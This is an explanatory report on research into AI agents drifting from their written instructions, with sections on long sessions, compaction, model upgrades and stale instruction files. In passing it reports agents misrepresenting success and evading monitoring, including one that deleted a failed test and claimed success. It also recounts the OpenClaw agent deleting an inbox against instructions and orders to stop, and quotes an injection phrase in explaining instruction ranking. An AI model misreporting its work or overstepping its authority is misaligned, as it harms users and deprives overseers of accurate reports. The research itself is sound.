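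Small failure rates also add up under a strict definition that requires a conversation to pass every question. GPT-5 passed each of the six procedural questions in 83% to 99% of its retail conversations. If the failures were independent, only about 70% of conversations would pass all six. Among its successful conversations, 73% actually did. Adding more requirements to such a test will therefore lower the pass rate even if the AI agent behaves exactly as before.

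The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about another 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. These rates are much lower than those in the experiments, partly because many real sessions give an agent no occasion to overstep and partly because the count includes only severe cases of two behaviours. They can't be used to estimate how often agents skip a routine check.

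Despite these differences, the results suggest that AI agents almost never follow a rule if doing so means leaving the user's request undone. Unaided, the four coding agents refused none of 118 banned contributions and handed over none of 37 protected steps. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where an agent could stay within its authority and still finish, agents did so or at least avoided the listed actions in about 81% of runs. This comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different models, but the coding agents' responses to feedback fit the same pattern. They readily added a missing check when somebody pointed it out, but rarely gave up a finished contribution.

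At the refund desk, "verify the customer's identity" adds a step before the agent pays the refund. "If the parcel arrived damaged, stop and pass the case to a supervisor" prevents the agent from finishing, so the shop should expect agents to have more trouble following that instruction and test it separately. The shop also can't assume that test results for one model apply to the next. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 come from the same company and ran in the same harness, yet one ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and the other in 92%.

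## Do AI agents move further from their instructions over time?

Skipped steps in separate tests count as drift only if an AI agent skips steps more often as it keeps working. Earlier cases can influence later ones through the text of a session, stored files or a change of model, but the evidence for these three is very uneven. Several studies found that models follow some rules less often late in a session. There is little evidence about stored files. Replacing the model can immediately make the agent follow its instructions more or less closely.

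### Within a session

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a rule that is easy to follow and check. The instruction file required it to begin every function (a named block of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Software then checked each function for the comment. In sessions without the file, the agent produced 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so when the comment appeared in other sessions, the agent was responding to the rule.

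Over 1,650 sessions and about 16,000 functions, McMillan varied four features that advice on instruction files often covers: the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None had a detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. It complied in 64.1% of functions when another file contradicted the rule and in 63.7% when none did. For file length and contradictions, the statistics favour no effect within the tested range. For the rule's position and the number of files, an effect of up to about six percentage points remains possible.

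The odds of compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code, by about 5.6% on average with each further function in a session. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a compliance rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If the effect were constant, fifteen more functions would reduce these odds to about 3.8 to 1 (9 × 0.944¹⁵), or a compliance rate of about 79%.

But the effect varied. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. After that, the agent still followed the rule 55% of the time. The decline also depended on the task. The table shows how often the agent added the comment in component files, which contain the building blocks of a web page.

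| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build an analytics page | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Rework a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

Only the first two tasks fit the idea that agents move steadily further from their instructions. The sidebar task also had a large gap from the start. Even in the two smallest tasks, where the agent usually wrote a single function, it left out the comment about one time in six.

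The order of the work may explain part of the trend. If an agent writes the main pages first and small helper functions later, and marks helper functions less reliably, compliance will fall even if session length has no effect. Comparing only component files reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since components differ too. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, without having planned to test for it, and therefore calls for independent replication. However, the average trend was in the same direction in a second software project and with a second model.

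How well agents keep following a rule also depends on whether it requires or prohibits something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models on a simulated server fault. On the second turn, the model received a policy with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and software checked the report against all eight rules. The table shows the compliance of one model, Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each point.

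| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

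Compliance fell considerably for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, but it held up almost as well for the other three prohibitions as for the requirements. The paper's title is therefore broader than its data. Gamage has results for individual rules from only three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, while Nemotron's went up and down. Both also left out the required audit mark in many replies. Gemma 4 31B barely changed and broke no rule in 178 trials of this version of the test, so a long conversation doesn't weaken every model's compliance.

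Gamage's explanation is that the policy gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Another possibility, which Gamage could not rule out, is that the model imitates its own replies. It can copy the incident numbers in its earlier replies, but the absence of bullet points gives it nothing visible to copy. Once it has used a bulleted list, it can copy that too. If this is right, a refund agent would probably keep notifying customers late in a session, because it can copy its earlier notifications, but may start to break a rule such as "never promise a payment date".

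Gamage tested whether length alone was the cause by also giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B unrelated text. Descriptions of twenty cloud-computing tools raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule by about 13 percentage points for Gemini and 7 for Llama. Neutral descriptions of similar length produced 38% of that increase for Gemini and none of it for Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length for these two models. Neither model has results for individual rules, so the test can't explain the decline in Mistral.

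All eight rules concerned formatting, which Gamage chose because safety training doesn't cover it. Gamage did not test whether a ban on disclosing passwords would weaken in the same way. Such a ban might hold better if training reinforces it. Gamage also didn't adjust for the length of the reports, so some of the measured decline may reflect longer reports, which have more places where a bullet point could appear.

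*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports evidence from real users in a randomised trial. Young adults reflected on their career plans over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering questions in an online form. The chatbot mainly talked, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here, but it had a system prompt to follow in sessions that typically lasted about twenty minutes. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the prompt limited replies to one or two sentences. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn.

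The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the form, not to short or long sessions, so it can't show that session length caused the decline. Participants averaged about 14 messages per session, so the late replies came mostly from longer sessions, which may have been harder from the start. The chatbot did worst in the third activity, where it had to get three concrete steps from the participant, with four details for each. It often packed several questions into one reply. The demands of this task, rather than time, may therefore explain some of the decline.

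The chatbot's largest departures from its prompt were present from the start and left no room for compliance to decline. The prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the chatbot challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% in the other study, where the prompt didn't ask for challenges. A manager who watched only for changes over time would have missed this gap.

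Hospital caregivers also cleaned their hands less often towards the end of a shift, probably because they were tired. A language model doesn't get tired, so a break won't help unless it clears or changes the text in the model's context window.

### When a summary replaces the instructions

In a long session, a rule can also disappear through compaction, the summarising of older text when the context window fills up. Suppose a supervisor tells a refund agent to hold all payments above €500. After 200 refunds, the summary might include the customers' names and the amounts but omit this instruction. A rule is safer in the system prompt, or in an instruction file that the software reloads after compaction.

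Compaction may have contributed to an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, had connected the AI agent OpenClaw to an email account. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" the inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware, the instruction to confirm was part of the conversation, and the large inbox filled the context window and triggered a compaction.

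Yue gave the instruction and saw the agent act against it, but the role of compaction is an inference. Confirming it would require reading the summary and checking that the instruction was missing. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also raises another possible cause, a "be proactive" instruction that may have stayed in the agent's files after Yue tried to delete them all beforehand. The agent could also have had Yue's instruction in its context window all along and not followed it, as happened when coding agents prepared contributions that their instruction files expressly banned.

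The agent's own account doesn't settle whether compaction was the cause. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, quotes the agent as replying that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That would count against compaction if the reply were reliable, but Yue had just asked whether it remembered, and the question put the instruction back into the conversation. The post also mentions that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a much smaller test inbox. If compaction was the cause, a test on a small inbox might never have revealed the problem, however long it ran.

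A single incident can't show how compaction usually affects behaviour. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 169 compactions in 57 long sessions donated by users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. At various points in a session, the researchers made a copy, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded it, so the question couldn't affect the original session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh conversation may name Python after hours of coding.

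Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. The researchers define "persona drift" as the difference between this score and the tested model's score after meaningless filler text of the same length. On average, drift changed by 0.03 points from before a compaction to after it, within the 0.08 points they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Compaction therefore neither restored the model's usual manner nor moved it further away.

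The difference also didn't build up over a session. It was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly after that. Parts of unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect to the real session, but filler didn't, so again the content of the text seems to have mattered more than its length. The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge's scores gave an average shift of 0.165 points, but a comparison of five judges gave conflicting results even on whether the average shift was towards or away from the usual manner. The effect also varied widely between models. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

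These results are about an AI agent's manner, such as whether it says it likes Python, and not about whether it follows procedures. An average over 169 compactions could also hide a few in which the summary dropped an important instruction, and questions about preferences wouldn't detect that. Ding and colleagues did test whether twelve models would follow a simple rule to answer with a single command and nothing else. The four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after text from a long coding session than after filler. Most of the others kept to it, although several gave far longer answers.

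The change in manner was easy to reverse. After a reminder of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words), nearly all models returned almost to the top of the scale. This suggests that the earlier text influences the model only until something more recent outweighs it.

### From one session to the next

There is little evidence on whether agents drift from one session to the next. McMillan tested instruction files written by people and excluded the notes that an AI agent writes for itself. Gamage started every trial from the beginning, and Ding and colleagues analysed each session separately. The career chatbot carried information from one day to the next, and 75% of its later sessions opened with a reminder of what the participant had last decided. But each day had a different activity, so any difference in how closely it followed its instructions on the first and fourth days could be due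 to the activity.

Stored text can influence what a model does. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a short role description and three "memories" of resisting pressure. In one memory, a manager asks the agent to skip a verification step, and the agent declines and explains the regulation. The researchers then gave the models workplace decisions and pushed them to break the rules. Gemma 4 31B complied in 97.1% of runs with the added text and 91.2% without it. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed no clear effect.

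The researchers wrote the memories themselves and never changed them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI agent adds to its own notes for months. It does suggest that the outcome depends on the model. The study didn't test memories of skipping a step, but if three memories of refusing to skip one can raise Gemma's compliance, a few memories of skipping one might lower it. Either kind of memory might have little effect on GLM.

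There is even less evidence on AI agents that edit their own instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that after the email incident, the agent promised to add Yue's request as a permanent rule. That edit would bring later sessions closer to what the user wants, unlike a note that turns one customer's exception into a general rule. One anecdote can't show which kind of edit is more common, or whether the agent would follow its new rule.

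A shop could measure this kind of drift by running two copies of its refund agent on the same stream of cases. One copy keeps its notes, and the shop erases the other's after every session. Each week, both copies also handle the same set of test refunds, and the shop discards any notes from the test. If the model, tools and written procedure stay the same, and the first copy skips more and more policy checks while the second doesn't, the notes must be responsible. The comparison would have to run for months, since a single wrong note could cause a sudden jump in skipped checks at any time.

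### When the model changes

Kang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether an agent's behavior changes when a company gives the same files to a different model. They ran 5,760 tests based on twelve scenarios from regulated fields. In each test, they asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision with several options, and then challenged its choice.

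Every model's responses expressed a strong commitment to the policy in every run, but with the role description and memories in place, Gemma broke the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. A company therefore could not have told the three models apart by asking each one whether it would follow the rules.

Running the same model a second time changed its compliance rate by less than one percentage point. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 points, between Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5, and between GLM and DeepSeek by 0.7. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. The 2.5-point difference may be too, because it was only just statistically significant and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. Even small differences matter when an agent handles many cases. If customers pressed a refund agent to bend a rule in 1,000 cases, these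 rates would imply about 29 violations with Gemma and 62 with GLM.

The three models come from different developers, but an upgrade within one company's range can have a larger effect. Using the same instruction file and the same version of Claude Code, McMillan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the required comment to 67.7% of functions and Claude Opus 4.6 to only 54.9%. Opus was the more capable model, so a team that upgraded to improve conformance would have reduced it. In the earlier test of coding agents, the newer of the two Codex models was far better at running the required checks. A later section covers tests in which researchers replayed old failures on newer models.

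A manager who sees only monthly figures could mistake the effect of a new model for gradual drift. Running the same test cases on the old and new models before switching would show how much of the change comes from the new model.

An agent's stored notes can further complicate replacing its model. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which notes with a fixed structure still worked after a model upgrade. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy changed by 9 to 13 percentage points, and whether it rose or fell depended on which model replaced which. A refund agent that has kept informal notes for a year may therefore behave differently after an upgrade, even if the new model follows the written procedure as well as the old one did.

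## How do AI agents' written instructions go out of date?

Instructions can go out of date without anyone editing them, as the refund agent's did when the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14. Most evidence on how instructions go out of date comes from software projects, because many of them publish their instruction files and a record of every change.

### Many files, few maintainers

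In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched for instruction files in 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. Of these projects, 26.3% had a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular ones. The median project had 818 words of instructions. A language model classified an average of 53% of a project's statements as rules and 30% as descriptions of the project. Descriptions can go out of date when the project changes, as can rules that name a folder or a tool.

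Most of these instruction sets (81.8%) had been edited after they were created. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found less activity in the 448 files whose changes it traced. The typical file had two recorded changes and one author, and 40.4% had only one recorded change. But the records came from a database of changes submitted by AI coding agents, so they will have missed other edits. A file may also still be correct after a year without edits.

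Instruction files in the same project can come to disagree when someone updates one but not another. The location-tracking app Dawarich has two kinds of instruction file, and they prescribe different programs for formatting code. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different files of the same project, and found that 16.1% of the pairs gave diverging guidance. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of the 386 pairs applied to different parts of a project.

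Maintainers can edit an instruction file without correcting its outdated lines. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three lines that each named a folder or file that had since moved. Maintainers had edited the files containing these lines 2, 13 and 4 times after the move without correcting the outdated line.

AI agents can make documents out of date through their own work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 add a workflow file to a personal collection of documents, some of which stated the number of workflow files. In all three runs without an automatic check, the agent added the file but did not update one or two of these counts.

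In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Treude and Baltes summarise their automatic check of 356 projects, which found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. Such a checker can raise false alarms, and it misses outdated rules that don't refer to code, such as "use 30 days as the refund period". A later section covers automated audits that look for stale text more broadly.

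### How written rules are born, revised and dropped

In 1958, James March and Herbert Simon described routines as performance programs. March later studied written rules with Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou. Their book *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000) describes how organisations create, revise and suspend rules. It builds on two earlier studies. In 1993, Zhou treated rule changes as chance events whose rate depends on the rule's age. In 1998, Schulz found that organisations create new rules more slowly as existing ones accumulate.

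*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks instructions over time in the instruction files of 1,867 public projects. Software split each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. Chakrabarti measured an instruction's age by the number of commits (saved sets of changes) that touched its file.

The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% over the file's life. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files account for much of this growth. Schulz's slowdown doesn't appear in these data. If anything, longer files gained slightly more instructions per commit than shorter ones.

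People often add an instruction because an agent has made a mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Nothing comparable prompts people to remove an instruction when it stops being useful.

Chakrabarti counted a commit as a rewrite if it removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions, and found that rewrites caused 67.2% of all disappearances. In 52 files with a long enough history before and after a rewrite, the median number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, fell by 73.1% in it, and grew by 4.8% per commit afterward. Because the files were much smaller after the rewrite, this faster percentage growth added fewer instructions per commit than before. Ten commits later, the files were still about 61% below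 their former size. Of the instructions that maintainers added back to a file, 60% had been removed by a rewrite.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw a similar cycle within six weeks. The rules for the AI agents working on the document collection grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A limit on the size of the main file didn't stop the growth, because rules moved into other files. Manual pruning then cut the total by about a third, but the rules grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

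### Why old instructions stay

In Chakrabarti's data, the older an instruction was, the less likely a maintainer was to delete it at the next commit. This is surprising if maintainers delete instructions mainly because they are out of date, since older instructions have had more time to become outdated.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that deleting an instruction safely requires knowing why someone added it. Suppose a refund agent is told to "ask for the order number" and to "match the customer's name with the account", and both instructions prevent payments to the wrong person. If the shop tests removing either one, the other still prevents the mistake, so each looks unnecessary. If it removes both, the mistake returns. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for the instructions would have to test every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added instruction. Ten instructions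 have 1,024 combinations, and the 39 in the median file have about 550 billion. Someone who remembers the reasons only has to check whether they still apply.

In the model, a maintainer deletes an instruction if it has become superfluous and the reason for it is still recoverable. Chakrabarti's estimates put the chance of the first at 7.2% per commit. The chance of the second starts at 100% and falls by a fifth with each commit, so it halves about every three commits. For an instruction that is *a* commits old, the chance of deletion is therefore:

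0.072 × 0.80ᵃ

This produces the following figures:

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of instructions still in the file |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 75% |

The chance of deletion falls so quickly that 74.5% of instructions are never deleted. If maintainers add five instructions per commit, they will have added 250 after 50 commits, and about 186 of these (250 × 0.745) will stay permanently. A few recent instructions that will later be deleted will also still be there. After 100 commits, the permanent total will be about 373, and it will keep growing at the same rate.

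If maintainers never forgot the reason for an instruction, its chance of deletion would stay at 7.2%. The file would then level off at about 69 instructions, because deletions (7.2% of 69, or about five) would equal additions.

The 74.5% covers only instructions that people delete one at a time, not rewrites, and a real file with 186 instructions might well be rewritten. Chakrabarti also inferred the forgetting from the pattern of deletions and did not ask any maintainers what they remembered. People did delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which supports the explanation because authors would probably remember their reasons better.

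Older instructions may also be deleted less often because bad ones are deleted early and the ones that remain are better. Chakrabarti tested this by fitting a curve for a mixture of fragile and durable instructions, which matched the data worse than the forgetting curve did. Directly measuring each instruction's quality would give stronger evidence. Maintainers may also have less time for each instruction as a file grows, but deletion still became less likely with age after Chakrabarti adjusted for file size.

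### Writing the reason down

If old instructions stay in place because the reasons for them are lost, recording the reasons should help, but most instructions don't include any. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives, meaning rules and permissions, come without a reason. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. The gap between the 26% of directives with reasons and the 0.9% is probably a matter of definition, since a language model reading a statement in context can detect reasons that a keyword search misses.

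Chakrabarti tested the remedy in an experiment based on IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that software can check, such as "no commas" or "exactly four paragraphs". One language model did the writing, and a second maintained its instructions. In each round, software checked the writing against two hidden requirements and returned only vague complaints, such as that the number of sentences was wrong. The second model had to work out the requirements from these complaints, and could then add or delete instructions. It started each round with the existing instructions but no memory of earlier rounds.

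In one version of the experiment, the maintaining model attached a comment to each instruction recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. Software removed these comments before the writing model saw the instructions. After 51 rounds in 184 tasks, the lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the original IFEval instructions, averaging 6.6 instructions instead of 2.2. The lists with comments were only 1.4% longer. Both met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions brought no benefit.

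The content of the comments mattered. Generic comments reduced the excess only to 147.9%. In a shorter test, free-form notes on strategy gave almost none of the benefit of the structured comments.

The experiment was highly artificial. Each task needed only two or three instructions, feedback arrived in every round, and the requirements never changed, so no instruction could go out of date. The results show that recorded reasons help a maintainer remove instructions that were unnecessary or wrong from the start. It is plausible, but untested here, that they would also help with instructions that were once correct, such as a refund period. Neither version learnt its task well, given that the original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements.

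A smaller test used 11 real instruction files. One language model reconstructed the reasons for the instructions from each project's history, and another pruned the file with or without those reasons. With the reasons, it deleted 17.1% of the instructions instead of 6.0%, and the agent that used the pruned file met 44.2% of the applicable requirements instead of 37.6%. The agent met 42.1% with the unpruned file, so pruning with reasons was only slightly better than not pruning. This fits McMillan's finding that file length had no detectable effect on compliance. The wrong lines in a long file may be a greater danger than its length.

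Recording the reason for a rule could also help when the model changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a rule that agents must check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, because an agent had quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same task, it read the newest entry first in all six runs, three with the rule and three without. Three runs without the rule can't prove that it is unnecessary, but a maintainer who knows which mistake and which model prompted it knows what to test.

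### When the text and the code disagree

An outdated instruction does the most harm if an agent follows it despite evidence that it is wrong. To test whether agents do this, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. In each one, the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require the "print" command for status messages while the code used a logging system. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention and also included the reverse of each conflict, so an agent's general preference for logging could not explain the result.

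Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature to every project. Each feature required four or five choices between the convention in the stale file and the one in the code. Each agent did this twice per project with an extra sentence in its instructions and twice without it, for 320 runs. Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code.

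Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but when it did, it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, it listed the existing modules and wrote that they "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed existing code to follow the file's conventions, and after 17 of these rewrites the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project.

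Xu and Wu attribute this to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code's software passes the file's instructions to the model with a note that it "MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the code only when it opens a file with a tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a web page with the hidden text "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same training would make a model rank a stale instruction above the code that disproves it. Codex CLI's software adds no such emphatic note, yet Codex CLI followed the file even more often than Claude Code did, so the emphasis isn't necessary.

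Testing this explanation directly would require varying the route, for instance by letting the agent find the same outdated text through a tool, but Xu and Wu kept the route constant. The agents may also have followed the file for a more ordinary reason. Someone who sees only a rule and some code that breaks it can't tell whether the rule is outdated or the programmers were careless, and siding with the owner's written rule is a defensible guess.

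### A one-sentence remedy and its limits

The extra sentence went into the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report every inconsistency. With this instruction, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Neither agent rewrote existing code. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, which gives a team what it needs to correct the file.

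In all 40 projects, however, the file was outdated and the code was consistent. The sentence giving precedence to the code could backfire in a half-finished migration. Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging, updates its instruction file first, and has converted three of eight modules. The file is now correct, but most of the code still follows the old convention. An agent that gives precedence to the code will probably write new print commands, which somebody will later have to convert.

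An instruction to follow existing code over the written rules would also do harm where practice has drifted from a good rule. If a project's rule is to store money in whole cents but its programmers have started using decimal fractions, the agent would use decimal fractions too. Similarly, a refund agent told to follow recent refunds over its written instructions would correctly adopt the 14-day refund period, but it would also stop verifying customers if its human colleagues had stopped.

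The instruction to report conflicts helps in all these cases because someone who knows the project's history can then decide which side is wrong. Xu and Wu also suggest training models to treat rules and descriptions differently. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "we use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check. Many lines are hard to classify, though. "Use print for progress messages" looks like a rule, even if its author only meant to describe what the code did at the time.

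### When an error reveals the stale line

Some stale instructions fail visibly. A command that names a missing folder produces an error, whereas code that follows an abandoned convention still works. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three stale lines that fail visibly: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. They planted 22 bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them in 732 runs, with the relevant line left stale, corrected or removed.

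Agents followed the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs and the stale procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated code location in 84 runs, because those tasks didn't require it. A stale line therefore matters only if the agent's task involves it. Despite the stale lines, the agents fixed the bug in 242 of the 244 runs, usually finding the right approach within a few steps.

The test command could still mislead the agents. It pointed to the old folder, which no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this line, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

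None of the 732 runs corrected the instruction file. The agents were asked only to fix the bug, so they weren't disobeying, but the next session will face the same obstacle. In the 133 runs that used a stale path, the agent mentioned the problem in its final report only 21 times and never suggested correcting the file.

Correcting the outdated line worked better than deleting it. With the outdated path removed from the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. With the test command removed, Sonnet needed as many steps as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

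The shop's outdated refund period is more like Xu and Wu's conventions than like a missing folder, because a refund on day 25 goes through without an error and nothing prompts the agent to look for the current rule.

### Rules that change during a task

A rule can also change after the agent has read it. According to Backslash Security, Claude Code reads a file once and doesn't refresh the model's copy if the file later changes. If a manager edits the refund policy at ten o'clock, a session that started at nine may apply the old policy until somebody restarts the session or has the agent reread the file.

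An agent given a new rule may still follow the old one, because the old one remains in its context window. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even advanced reasoning models can answer with an old value after an update, an error it calls "stale binding". In open models, whose inner workings researchers can examine, the new value was still recoverable when the model gave the old one, so the model had kept the new information but failed to select it. Tests on two model families traced this failure to attention (the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the answer), which favoured the old values.

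*Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) states that when business rules change mid-task, agents repeat outdated decisions "in over a third of test cases". The figure appears to come from the only benchmark study among its references, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), but that study measured something else.

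In that study, agents handled invented cases in fields such as finance and healthcare and chose one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determined which action was best. The agents had no written procedure and had to infer the rule from the results of cases they tried. Partway through, the researchers changed the rule without telling them, replacing one of the factors that mattered and reversing the effect of another.

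Wang and colleagues asked the agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, though this figure doesn't measure whether the agents repeated their decisions. The change also affected decisions: among the six of eight models that had performed above chance, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterward and recovered only partly. But much of the difficulty was unrelated to the change, since scores were only 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same throughout.

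The study shows that agents are slow to notice an unannounced change in how their surroundings work. This could matter at a refund desk if, for example, a new kind of fraud made a previously safe shortcut costly. The study doesn't show how often agents ignore a new written rule. To measure that, a shop could change the refund period halfway through two test sessions, editing the file without notice in one and sending the agent a message in the other, then count the later refunds in each that still follow the old period.

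The shop would also have to decide which refunds count as errors, because an old rule can still be the right one for an old case. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business tasks, includes both current and historical guidance for this reason, and gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers a past incident. A customer who bought a lamp when the shop allowed returns for 30 days may still have 30 days to return it after the period drops to 14. If the instruction gives only "14 days", the agent would refuse this customer, so the instruction also needs to include the date the new period starts and whether that date refers to the purchase or the return.

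## When should practice depart from the procedure?

A refund agent can follow its instructions and still make a mistake, for example by turning a customer away because of an outdated rule. Safety researchers have long disagreed about how freely people should depart from written rules.

### Rules to follow or rules to adapt

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two models of how procedures make work safe. In the rule-following model, the procedure is the best and safest way to do the job. Applying it takes little thought because each situation calls for particular steps. An organisation becomes safer by teaching and enforcing the procedure. In the adaptation model, the procedure is a resource for people whose circumstances its writers couldn't fully foresee. Safety depends on how well those people judge when and how to adapt it, so the organisation should develop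 that skill and find out why practice differs from the procedure.

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) describes a similar division in research on workplace safety rules since 1986. In the top-down view, rules are fixed limits that management imposes on workers, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up view, workers are experts who create rules locally and keep changing them. The refund desk's unwritten custom of giving gift recipients store credit would be a violation in the top-down view and a rule the workers had made in the bottom-up view.

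The best-known evidence for enforcing rules comes from aviation, where a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker points out that this proves little without a comparison with safe flights, which may include just as many departures. A better argument for the rule-following model is that people who adapt a rule see only part of the system. Each of the military units over Iraq adapted the rules to its own work while relying on the others to follow the original ones. A refund worker who skips the identity check because the bank also screens payments may not find out if the bank stops screening.

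Strong cases also support the adaptation model. Crews on naval aircraft carriers wrote down little of what they did, even as their aircraft became heavier, and still had a remarkable safety record. This shows that dangerous work can be safe without detailed written procedures, but it does not show that ignoring existing procedures is safe. In the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States, obeying a rule was dangerous. According to Dekker, the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required.

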